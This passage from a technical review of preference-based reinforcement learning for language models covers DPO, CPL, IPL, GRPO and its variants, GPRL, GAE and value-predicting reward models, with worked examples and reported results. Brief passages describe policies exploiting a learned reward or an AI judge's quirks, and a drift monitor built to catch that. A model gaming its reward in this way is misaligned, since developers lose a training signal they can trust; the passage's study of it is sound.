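$$V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \lambda\ln\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + \sum_t\big(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V^*(s_{t+1})]\big).$$

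The last sum measures luck, and DPO leaves it out. In the earlier gamble between P and Q, with $\lambda = 1$ and a reference policy that chooses P and Q equally often, the optimal policy chooses Q 88% of the time, because Q is worth 2 more on average. If the judge compares outcomes, DPO chooses Q only 48.8% of the time, which is the share of comparisons that Q wins. DPO can only reproduce this share because its loss depends on which action was taken, not on how the gamble turned out.

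CPL remains correct when transitions are random if the judge compares decisions, since luck does not affect regret. If the judge reacts to the outcome, CPL fails in the same way as DPO. IPL can handle random transitions in principle, because its formula contains the expected next value and its convergence proof uses the true transition probabilities. But a fixed dataset usually records only one next state for each step. If the algorithm uses that state in place of the expectation, the outcome of the gamble cancels out of IPL's predictions too.

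Chen and colleagues find a similar divide for their algorithm, which learns from total rewards. With deterministic transitions, it can compute the total reward directly from differences between successive value estimates, but random transitions require a harder optimisation with a second class of functions. Methods that need no formula linking the optimal policy to the reward avoid this problem, including policy gradients on a learned reward and Zhang and Ying's ZPG, which uses only the local difference between two policies.

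Differences between the policies that produced the data can look like luck. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, describe a dataset in which a weak policy does better from one state and the optimal policy does better from another. A learner that assumes all the data came from the optimal policy attributes the contradiction to chance. Their method, PPL, labels each segment with the policy that produced it and measures regret by what that policy would go on to achieve. With a reference policy, the score of a step is

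$$\lambda\left[\ln\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} - \text{expected later divergence of the labelled policy from } \pi^*\right].$$

If the labelled policy in the two-step example chooses at random, choosing A scores $0.19 - 0.43 = -0.24$, the same as choosing B. This tie is correct because A and B are equally good for an agent that acts at random afterwards. CPL's score, by contrast, always favours A. Cho and colleagues report significant gains on simulated robot tasks, including when the data come from a mixture of policies. The method requires a record of which policy produced each segment, which many collections of human comparisons lack.

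### Actions that the data do not cover

Suppose the judge has compared Ad, Bc and Bd but never Ac. DPO's loss then depends only on the ratios among the probabilities of the three compared trajectories. The loss is the same whether the policy picks Ac 1% or 90% of the time, even though DPO's derivation starts with a penalty for leaving the reference. With a uniform reference, an agent that applied this penalty explicitly to its own trajectories would incur a penalty for jumping to 90%.

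CPL has the same gap. Hejna and colleagues close part of it by multiplying the losing segment's log-probabilities by a factor below 1. Suppose a state's winning and losing actions have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, leaving 0.7 for actions outside the data. Raising the two to 0.6 and 0.3 does not change the original loss, because their ratio is still 2. With a factor of one half, the lead inside the logistic function rises from $-0.46\lambda$ to $0.09\lambda$, so training now favours the actions in the data. IPL has stronger protection because its policy learns by imitating recorded actions, and its value function can also learn from uncompared trajectories. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) instead fits a reward to comparisons within a pessimistic actor-critic method, which judges policies by cautious estimates of their value,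 and proves a bound for the resulting policy.

The other remedy is to collect new comparisons from the current policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple version in which each round samples pairs of responses from the latest model, has the judge compare them and runs DPO on the new batch. As the model improves, it produces better responses more often, so each batch contains more information about them than the one before.

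Suppose the reference policy picks Ac once in 1,000 tries and the other three trajectories equally often. Then only 0.2% of sampled pairs include Ac. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the optimal policy picks Ac 18% of the time, so about a third of sampled pairs include Ac once the trained policy is close to optimal.

Kim and colleagues prove a large gap between the two approaches for models whose log-probabilities are linear in known features. Let $C$ measure how poorly the starting policy covers the features that matter. On-policy DPO needs about $C \ln(1/\epsilon)$ comparisons to reach an error of $\epsilon$, provided each batch is large enough. In the worst case, a learner trained only on responses from the starting policy needs on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$. The logarithmic rate applies while poor coverage is the main obstacle. It cannot hold for arbitrarily small errors, because estimating a noisy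 preference to within $\epsilon$ takes at least on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ answers.

Their experiments on language models agree with the theory. On-policy DPO outperformed the off-policy version and improved steadily from round to round, while some existing methods got worse with more rounds. Online DPO also did far better than offline DPO in the grid-world tests of ZPG. Both versions rely on a formula that assumes deterministic transitions, so randomness alone can't explain the collapse of the offline version.

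Kim and colleagues also get good coverage from a sampling plan constructed before training begins, choosing pairs that are informative about every feature. Mixing these pairs with the model's own responses gives convergence in two rounds, whatever the starting coverage. The plan depends on knowing the features, which is a strong requirement for a language model. Repeated training against one AI judge can also teach a model that judge's quirks. The convergence proof does not account for this because it assumes correct Bradley-Terry answers.

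### Regret or summed reward

CPL assumes that people compare regret, while IPL assumes that they compare summed reward. The two models predict the same preferences between complete responses to the same prompt, so the choice between them does not affect DPO, but it does matter for short segments.

In the two-step example, a judge who adds up rewards is indifferent between the single steps A and B, so CPL gives each a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.607 for A and 0.393 for B. More comparisons of this kind cannot correct the error. IPL infers from the same indifference only that the immediate rewards are equal, and it relies on comparisons of later steps to learn that A leads to higher rewards afterward.

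IPL also handles the opposite mistake better. If people compare regret, its implied reward approximates the optimal advantage, and Hejna and colleagues show that the earlier result, that an exact advantage is harmless as a reward, also holds for the regularised objective. The remaining risk is that the unknown constant can make loops attractive. IPL's squared penalty limits this constant but does not determine it. IPL is therefore the safer of the two when a designer is unsure how people judge segments, though it requires bootstrapping. The human evidence favours regret only modestly. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead studies how to influence people so that their answers fit the model an algorithm assumes.

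### Learning a new task from a few comparisons

All these methods train a separate policy for each task. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) trains one transformer on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one without changing its parameters. The transformer takes the current state and a small set of comparisons from the new task as input, and outputs an action.

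When the judge compares two actions at each step, Dong and colleagues' method, ICPO, fits this policy directly. Its loss has the form of the DPO loss with a uniform reference policy, except that the losing action's log-probability is multiplied by a factor below 1, as in CPL. When the judge compares whole trajectories, they learn a reward first. A second transformer uses the comparisons to assign a reward to each step, so that each trajectory's total reward matches the judge's preferences. An existing in-context method then learns from the reward-labelled data.

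They tested both versions on unseen tasks, with at most three trajectories of comparisons each. In a dark room where the agent must find a hidden goal, a transformer trained with true rewards and optimal actions did best, but ICPO matched it when the comparisons came from good behaviour. On a task where a robot hand must reach a target, ICPO did better than that transformer. Trajectory comparisons gave weaker results than step-by-step ones, but the results were still better than those of soft actor-critic trained from scratch on the new task for 1,000 episodes.

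The step-by-step results depend on simulated answers that favoured the action with the higher optimal advantage, so each answer took the rest of the episode into account. A person would need to know a good deal about how to perform the task to give such answers at every step.

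## Policy gradients for language models, with scores compared within a group

Unlike DPO, RLHF keeps the learned reward and uses policy gradients to train the language model to increase it, based on responses generated during training. Each response gets one score after its last token, which is enough to estimate a policy gradient. These estimates are noisy, and the algorithms differ mainly in the baseline they subtract from the score to reduce the noise.

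### One score per response

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ either as a sequence of token actions $y_1, y_2, \dots$ or as a single action, like the two readings of DPO. In both cases, REINFORCE estimates the policy gradient, with the score as the return. The score comes from a reward fitted to comparisons or, in mathematics and programming, from a program that checks the answer and returns 1 or 0. Much of the theory below assumes such a checker.

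Developers also subtract a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. A policy gradient method has to estimate this penalty from sampled tokens. *AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) gives the usual estimator, $r - \ln r - 1$, where $r$ is the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the current model's. This estimator is correct on average and never negative. For a token with a probability of 0.5 under the current model, it gives 0.023 if the reference probability is 0.4 and 0.018 if it is 0.6. The plain log ratio, $-\ln r$, is also correct on average, but it gives $+0.22$ and $-0.18$ in these two cases.

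### PPO's clipped objective

Writing responses takes most of the computation, so trainers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) corrects for this with the ratio $q_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ and limits how far an update can exploit old data. With an advantage estimate $\hat A_t$ for each token, it maximises

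$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \min\Big(q_t \hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(q_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\Big)\right],$$

minus the KL penalty. The clip replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint.

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.5. If the token's advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.6 and is flat after that, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. If the advantage is negative, the token stops contributing once its probability falls to 0.4. Taking the minimum preserves the gradient when the policy has moved the wrong way. For example, if the probability of a token with a positive advantage has fallen to 0.3, the unclipped term is smaller, so the gradient still raises the probability. Updates to other tokens can still move a token's probability outside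 the clipping range. On the first update from each batch, every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect.

Yao et al., in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, derive two general principles for learning from an older policy's responses: regularise the updates and shape the distribution of the training data.

### Estimators without a critic

PPO gets its advantages from a critic, a second network that is expensive to train and store. A cheaper baseline comes from drawing a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and scoring each against the others. REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline uses

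$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

This is a valid baseline because the other responses do not depend on response $i$. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{sd}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

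GRPO then gives every token in the response this same advantage and uses it in PPO's objective. According to *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026), the two algorithms differ only in how they compute the advantage.

If the four trajectories of the two-step example form one group, the estimators give these advantages:

| Trajectory | Score | Leave-one-out | Minus group mean | GRPO |
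|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ac | 2 | +1.33 | +1 | +1.41 |
| Ad | 0 | −1.33 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Bc or Bd | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Including a response's own score in the mean breaks the rule for baselines, but the effect is mild. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* that it multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$, which is three quarters here. A larger learning rate makes up for this.

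Subtracting the group's mean score suits rewards learned from preferences. Comparisons do not determine a reward's zero point, so a learned reward might score every answer to one question near 10 and every answer to another near −3. Without a baseline, these offsets would add a lot of noise to the gradient, but subtracting the mean removes them exactly. For example, scores of 12, 10, 11 and 11 give the same advantages as 2, 0, 1 and 1.

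The cancellation requires every response in the group to have the same starting point. De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) point out in *Follow the Winners* that this is easy to arrange for a written answer but not for an agent that works on a live service or investigates a security incident. Their method instead draws small sets of past trajectories from a replay buffer and trains the policy to imitate the best one in each set. It matched GRPO and PPO on a puzzle game and on search tasks, but its sets can mix easy starting points with hard ones.

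### What dividing by the standard deviation distorts

Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores makes the update independent of the reward's scale. This is convenient because comparisons determine that scale only under an assumption about the judge's errors. But the division also removes information about which prompts matter. Scores of 1.01, 0.99, 1 and 1 produce the same GRPO advantages as 2, 0, 1 and 1. If the learned reward is typically off by 0.1, the first group's ranking is mostly noise, yet it moves the policy as strongly as the second group's.

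With a checker that returns 0 or 1, the effect has an exact form. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, consider a group with $k$ correct answers. Let $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ be the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect responses. Ignoring the clip and the KL penalty, GRPO's update for the prompt is

$$S\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-), \qquad S = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

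where $S$ is the standard deviation of the scores. Without the division, the multiplier is $S^2$. In a group of eight, an even split gets 0.5 with the division and 0.25 without it, while a single correct answer gets 0.33 and 0.11. Division therefore raises the weight of the lopsided group from 44% to 66% of the even one's.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) says this gives nearly unanimous groups the strongest signal, which is true of individual advantages. A lone correct answer among eight gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 in an even split. But the group's total update is smaller, because the other seven answers get only −0.38 each.

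In a large group, the division changes the objective from the success rate $p$ to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which is steepest near 0 and 1. Suppose one change to the policy would raise success on a hard problem from 5% to 10%, and another would raise success on a medium one from 50% to 58%. The second change adds more correct answers, but GRPO favours the first because it raises the arcsine objective by 0.19, compared with 0.16 for the second.

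Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this effect from recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. Division raised the share of the gradient that comes from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. This is not necessarily harmful, since in a controlled run with 6,000 simulated prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones while the version without division stalled. Small groups weaken the effect, because a group whose answers all get the same score contributes nothing to the gradient. At a success rate of 5%, two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups with identical scores and samples more.

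Dividing by the response's length causes a separate distortion. With an advantage of −1, each token of a 100-token answer gets −0.01, but each token of a 1,000-token answer gets only −0.001. Yari and Koto observe that this weakens the penalty on long bad answers and favours shorter answers among good ones. Dr. GRPO, another variant, removes both divisions.

### A gradient built from pairs

The leave-one-out estimate can be rewritten so that every score appears only in a difference. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of response $i$. Zhou and colleagues show that the estimate for one prompt is

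$$\hat g = \binom{G}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \tfrac12\,(g_i - g_j)(R_i - R_j).$$

An average of this kind over all pairs in a sample is called a U-statistic. A theory of its errors, dating from 1948, divides the estimate into three uncorrelated parts: the true gradient, the error that would remain if the baseline were the exact value of the prompt, and a remainder from estimating the baseline from other responses instead. The squared error of the second part shrinks as $1/G$ and that of the third as $1/G^2$. DeepSeek's original system used groups of 64, for which the remainder is negligible.

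With a large group, the group mean therefore works as well as a critic that predicts each prompt's expected score exactly. If the squared length of $g_i$ is uncorrelated with the score, it is also the best baseline that depends only on the prompt. The result does not cover a critic that updates its estimate during the response. The main analysis also leaves out the standard deviation, the clip and the KL penalty, which Zhou and colleagues treat in a supplement.

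A larger group leaves room for fewer prompts. For $B$ prompts with $G$ responses each, Gong and colleagues give the mean squared error of the gradient as

$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)},$$

where $c_1$ measures how much the gradient differs between prompts, and $c_2$ and $c_3$ measure variation among responses to the same prompt. For a fixed total $BG$, the best group size is $1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. If $c_3$ is 49 times $c_1$, for example, the best size is 8. Zhou and colleagues argue that the best size depends only on the data and the model's architecture. Gong and colleagues found that it also shifts during training. They re-estimated it about every 50 updates, and the resulting models did better on mathematics and programming tasks than models trained with fixed group sizes.

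### Win rates in place of scores

Because the pairwise formula contains only $R_i - R_j$, a preference margin can take its place and no response needs a score. With the margin $\rho(y_i \succ y_j) - \tfrac12$, the estimate follows the gradient of the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself. Each response's advantage is then its win rate against the rest of the group, minus one half:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \ne i} \rho(y_i \succ y_j) - \tfrac12.$$

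In the four-trajectory group, Ac beats Ad 88% of the time and beats Bc and Bd 73% of the time each. Its average win rate is 78%, which is 0.28 above one half, so its advantage is $+0.28$. Ad gets $-0.28$, and Bc and Bd get 0. If each trajectory also counts as half a win against itself, which corresponds to using the full group mean, the advantages become $+0.21$, $-0.21$, 0 and 0. The scores give $+1$, $-1$, 0 and 0.

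The two kinds of advantage differ more when one score is extreme. Suppose the learned reward for Ac is 10 instead of 2. Its score-based advantage rises from 1 to 7, but its win-rate advantage rises only from 0.21 to 0.37 and can never exceed one half. This limit protects training against a gross error in the learned reward, but it also hides a real difference of that size, as in the earlier example of the rare disaster.

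*From Perception to Punchline* (2025) uses a related method to train a model that writes memes. The method adds up each candidate's probabilities of beating the others and turns the resulting ranking into a target distribution for the policy.

Yari and Koto argue that GRPO wastes information because it reduces up to about $G^2$ comparisons in a group to $G$ advantages. They add a DPO-style loss over all pairs whose scores differ by more than a set margin. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on school mathematics, this raised accuracy on one set of competition problems from 45.0% to 47.8%, while accuracy on the school problems fell from 90.4% to 90.2%. But every comparison in these groups follows from the $G$ scores, so the extra loss adds no information, and its benefit must come from weighting the responses differently. Averaging loses more information when a judge compares the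 responses directly. For example, if three responses beat one another in a cycle with equal probability, each has an advantage of zero.

### Groups of two and the link to DPO

If a group contains only one correct and one incorrect response, GRPO's gradient without the clip or the KL penalty is $\tfrac12(g^+ - g^-)$. DPO's update for the same pair is

$$\lambda\,\big(1 - \sigma(\lambda\Delta)\big)\,(g^+ - g^-),$$

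where $\Delta$ is the preferred response's lead in log ratio to the reference model. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, conclude that GRPO is a contrastive loss like DPO's, one that makes good examples more likely relative to bad ones. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) and *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) extend the correspondence to larger groups. With binary scores, GRPO's gradient is a positively weighted average of $g^+ - g^-$ over all pairs of a correct and an incorrect response.

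The weights still matter because they determine where training stops. DPO's weight falls as the model learns to predict the judge's answer, and training settles where the log ratios match the frequency of the answers. GRPO's weight stays at one half for every pair with different scores, so without a penalty for drift it keeps raising the better response's probability toward one. GRPO also trains on the current model's own responses, while standard DPO uses a fixed dataset.

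When the two responses in a group of two have different scores, dividing by the standard deviation always gives advantages of exactly $+1$ and $-1$. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the reward term then depends only on the probability that one response outscores the other, as in Nash learning. GRPO thus maximises a win rate according to a judge that always prefers the higher-scoring response. With a learned reward, this discards the size of the score difference, so the update is the same whether Ac is worth 1.5, 2 or 3 when its partner is Bc. With a binary checker, the effect is useful because every pair with different scores has the same standard deviation, which removes the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts.

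Wu and colleagues compared groups of 2 and 16 on mathematics problems, using three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Training with groups of 2 took 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the time needed with groups of 16, and kept 98.1% of the average performance. Some individual losses were larger. After training with groups of 16, one 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 56.4% of a set of competition problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 46.8% after training with groups of 2. All the scores came from checkers, so the experiments do not show whether two responses are enough with a noisy learned reward.

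### Several dimensions of preference

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use pairwise margins in a GRPO-style algorithm, GPRL. They argue that any single score leaves out part of what people value, and that training exploits whichever quality the score is most sensitive to. Their preference model therefore gives each response $k$ pairs of coordinates, one pair for each dimension of preference. If response $i$ has coordinates $(a_i, b_i)$ in some dimension, its margin over response $j$ there is

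$$m_{ij} = b_i a_j - a_i b_j.$$

Swapping the responses changes only the sign. If every $a$ is the same, the margin is an ordinary difference in scores, but in general it can also represent cyclic preferences. The model learns the dimensions from comparisons, without labels for qualities such as accuracy or style. For each prompt, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Sample eight responses and compute their margins in each dimension with a fixed preference model.
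2. Average each response's margins over the other seven.
3. In each dimension separately, subtract the mean of these averages and divide by their standard deviation.
4. Add up the results over the dimensions, and use the sum as the advantage in PPO's clipped objective.

The separate normalisation in step 3 prevents a dimension with large margins from dominating the sum. Umer and colleagues also prove that GPRL rejects a response that gains in one dimension if its weighted losses in other dimensions are larger. The result follows directly from adding up the dimensions, so it doesn't show that the losses will be larger when a model exploits its reward.

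A drift monitor checks for such exploitation. It computes each dimension's share of the total variance in the averages from step 2 and measures the KL divergence of these shares from their starting values. If the divergence exceeds 0.2, a controller lowers the weight of dimensions whose share has grown and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose three dimensions start with equal shares and one grows to 70%, leaving 15% for each of the others. The divergence is then 0.28, so the controller's first adjustment reduces the weight of the growing dimension from 1 to 0.56 and raises the other two weights to 1.22.

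The main experiment trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three epochs and compared GPRL with GRPO on a Bradley-Terry reward. The reward models had 8 billion parameters and were fitted to the same comparisons. The trained models were tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The table also includes GPO, an earlier method that updates the policy in rounds, with a 2-billion-parameter version of the same kind of preference model.

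| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Length relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Bradley-Terry reward | 41.92% | 40.51% | 1.00 |
| GPO | 37.74% | 48.25% | 1.36 |
| GPRL | 56.51% | 48.33% | 0.85 |

### What the ablations isolate

Umer and colleagues also changed one setting at a time. The table gives the length-controlled win rate after three epochs with the 8-billion-parameter preference model.

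| Version of GPRL | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method, three dimensions | 56.51% |
| No drift controller | 52.84% |
| One normalisation shared by all dimensions | 52.34% |
| Groups of two | 47.83% |
| One dimension | 44.21% |

The version with one dimension scores only slightly above GRPO, so the new kind of preference model is not enough to explain the gain. Moving to three dimensions adds 12 points, but it also introduces separate normalisation and allows the controller to act, which it can never do with one dimension because the variance share is always 100%. The comparison also does not test whether cyclic preferences matter. The experiments do not include a run with three ordinary scalar rewards, each normalised separately, which would help to separate the value of several dimensions from the value of representing cycles. Umer and colleagues also do not report how accurately the two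 kinds of reward model predict new comparisons, so part of the gain may come from a better model of the same data.

The evidence for the controller is mixed. After five epochs, the model scored 56.47% with the controller and 47.82% without it, so the controller seems to prevent a late decline. But after two epochs, the version without it was ahead, by 55.92% to 53.96%. Stopping that run early would have achieved nearly the full method's score, although a developer would need some outside test to know when to stop. Drift without the controller was also only 0.11 after three epochs, well below the threshold of 0.2. Unless drift had briefly crossed the threshold earlier, the controller would have had nothing to correct, and the gap of 3.7 points would reflect chance differences between runs. Each setting has only one reported score, so we can't tell whether it does.

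The method also allows the weight of each dimension to depend on the prompt, but the experiments behind the main results set all these weights to 1 before the controller's adjustments.

GPRL's poor result with groups of two contrasts with Wu and colleagues' finding. In a group of two, each dimension is reduced to a win or a loss, and the drift monitor's variance estimates are very noisy. The group-of-two run also appears to have trained on a quarter as many responses as the full method.

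All the headline figures depend on a language model as judge, and none of the tests used human judges. GPRL's lead over GRPO is 14.6 points with the length correction and 7.8 without it, and its lead over GPO disappears without it. The correction is reasonable, since GPO's answers are much longer, but it makes the size of the gain depend on a statistical model of the judge's bias. Umer and colleagues note that the judge's biases apply to every method, but they may not affect every method equally, because the methods produce answers of different lengths and styles. GPRL also leads on the other three benchmarks, though on Arena-Hard its win rate is 1.3% against 0.8% for GRPO, a difference of two or three answers in 500.

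## What a learned value function adds when feedback comes only at the end

GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, although most tokens have little effect on how good the response is. A critic can distinguish between tokens because it estimates the expected score at every point in the response. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward model stays fixed while the critic keeps training as the policy changes and produces a value for every token in a single pass.

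### Generalised advantage estimation

The standard way to turn a critic's values into advantages is generalised advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the TD error $\delta_t$ of TD(0), which credits an action with the change in value that follows it. Adding the next few TD errors replaces more of the critic's estimate with observed reward. GAE averages over every possible number of steps, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each one, and the average simplifies to

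$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

This $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the penalty strength, also written $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is a single TD error. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate values cancel and leave $R - V(s_t)$, so the critic serves only as a baseline.

Suppose the agent in the two-step example follows the uniform policy and samples Ac, which scores 2. The average score is 1, so without a critic, A and c both get an advantage of $+1$. An exact critic assigns a value of 1 to both the start and the state after A. The TD error is then 0 for A and $+1$ for c, which are the true advantages. With GAE, A gets an advantage estimate of $\lambda$.

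The $+1$ for A is noise, not systematic error, because sampling Ad gives A an advantage of $-1$ just as often. A critic removes this noise but can introduce bias. The last column of the table shows what happens if the critic wrongly estimates the value of the state after A as 1.5.

| $\lambda$ | Advantage of A after Ac, exact critic | Advantage of A after Ad, exact critic | Average advantage of A, wrong critic |
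|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The same mistake does not bias the choice between c and d, because it lowers both advantages by 0.5, as a change of baseline would. A value error introduces bias only through the value of the state that an action leads to.

Schulman and colleagues interpret GAE as reward shaping. The TD errors are the rewards after potential-based shaping with the critic as the potential, and GAE sums them with a steeper discount, $\gamma\lambda$. Comparisons of whole trajectories don't determine how the total reward is divided among the steps, but the critic provides one way to divide it. If $\lambda = 1$, the choice of division does not affect the average gradient.

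In long responses, tiny changes in $\lambda$ matter. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and 1,000 tokens, the final score reaches the first token with a weight below $10^{-22}$, so updates to the early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic's estimates. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) compared $\lambda = 1$ with $\lambda = 0.999888$ on a set of reasoning puzzles. The smaller value keeps about 40% of the final score's weight at the first of 8,192 tokens, and it produced clearly higher rewards than $\lambda = 1$. Earlier studies that tried only 1 and 0.95 could not have found this improvement.

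### A reward model that also predicts values

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the critic in PPO as another copy of the language model that predicts the return at each token, usually net of KL penalties. Developers often initialise it from the reward model, which is a poor starting point because the Bradley-Terry loss applies only to the reward model's output at the last token, so its earlier outputs are close to noise.

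Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains those outputs too. The method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss for each response. Let $r_k$ be the output after token $k$ and $r_K$ the output at the end. A bar marks a target that the update treats as fixed:

$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + 0.01 \sum_{k<K} (r_k - \bar r_K)^2 + 0.1 \sum_{k<K} (r_k - \bar r_{k+1})^2.$$

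The middle term trains each output to match the response's final score (a Monte Carlo target), and the last term trains it to match the next output (a TD target). With unlimited data, either term makes $r_k$ the average final score of responses with the same beginning. The TD term does this only because its target is held fixed. Otherwise, each output would settle halfway between the previous output and the expected next one.

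The average is over the responses in the training data, so TCRM learns the values of whatever policy generated them. In the two-step example, the output after A tends to 1 if half of the trajectories that begin with A continue with c, and to 1.8 if 90% of them do.

Nikulkov trained these models on about 72,000 preference pairs and tested them on held-out pairs, including a test using only the first half of each response. The table compares TCRM with a standard reward model and a model trained with a DPO-style loss, whose log ratios can also serve as token-level rewards.

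| Base model | Standard, halfway | TCRM, halfway | DPO-style, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 78.3% |

On complete responses, the 32-billion-parameter TCRM model was right 93.6% of the time, the standard model 93.5% and the DPO-style model 82.6%. The DPO-style model's log ratios carry information about partial responses, as the Q-function reading of DPO suggests, but the model is considerably less accurate than the other two on complete responses.

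TCRM's accuracy depends on the source of the comparisons. Halfway through a response, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was 84.6% accurate on the dataset it was trained on and 58.0% accurate on another, although its accuracy on complete responses fell just as sharply. It was also poor at locating errors in mathematical solutions when trained on general preferences, with an F1 score of 23.7 out of 100. Training on whether final answers were correct raised the score to 44.9, while a model of similar size trained on labels for each step reached 73.5.

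In PPO, one frozen TCRM network can replace both the reward model and the critic. With 8-billion-parameter models, this cut peak memory by 27%, from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes, and the time per training step by 19%. Scores from an independent reward model were about the same as with ordinary PPO. Another version kept the reward model frozen and trained a small set of extra weights on top of it as the critic. It saved the same amount of memory but no time. In a comparison judged by Gemini 3 Pro, this version's responses won 33.7% of the time and ordinary PPO's won 34.3%. The remaining comparisons were ties or depended on the order in which the responses were presented.

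All of these PPO runs used $\lambda = 1$, so they show that TCRM is an adequate baseline but do not test whether its values are accurate enough to bootstrap from. Nikulkov also moved the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, because a frozen TCRM model cannot predict future penalties.

### When a frozen critic falls behind the policy

A frozen critic estimates values for an old policy, so bootstrapping from it can mislead the agent. Suppose the critic in the two-step example is exact for the uniform policy and then stays fixed. With $\lambda = 0$, the agent learns to choose c after A. A is now worth 2, but the critic's estimate is still 1, the same as for B, so the agent never learns to prefer A. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent does learn to prefer A, because A followed by c gets an advantage of $2 - 1 = +1$ and B gets 0.

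Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, rely on a frozen critic even more heavily. They skip the reward model, train a Q-function by TD on stored responses, freeze it and use its output as the advantage. The final reward can be a rating, or $+1$ for the preferred response of a pair and $-1$ for the other, and the two gave similar results. The $\pm 1$ reward discards the pairing, so a good response that lost to a better one gets the same reward as a bad one. To adapt the Q-function to different policies, they give it a sample of the policy's answers to other questions as an extra input.

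They report results that match or exceed those of PPO and other methods on standard chat benchmarks, with 30 to 40% less memory and 30 to 45% less training time. They also argue that a critic trained during RLHF adds no information to a fixed reward model, so pretraining the values is equivalent. But their proof assumes that the pretrained Q-function is accurate for the policy being trained. A critic that learns from fresh responses gets information about how the policy has changed, which the frozen critic in the example lacks.

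### Where GRPO catches up with PPO

GRPO avoids the critic's errors but not the noise, and a larger batch reduces noise without reducing bias. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, use this to predict when each method is better. They consider only the direction of the estimated gradient, because common optimisers largely ignore its length. Two numbers describe an estimator. Its alignment $\kappa$ is the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true one. Its noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of a single trajectory's estimate divided by the squared length of the average gradient. With a batch of $B$ trajectories, the expected cosine is about

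$$\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

More data brings the cosine closer to $\kappa$ but never above it. Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, while GRPO has 1 and 1,000. With 100 trajectories, the cosine is 0.57 for PPO and 0.30 for GRPO. With 10,000, it is 0.80 and 0.95. The two are equal at

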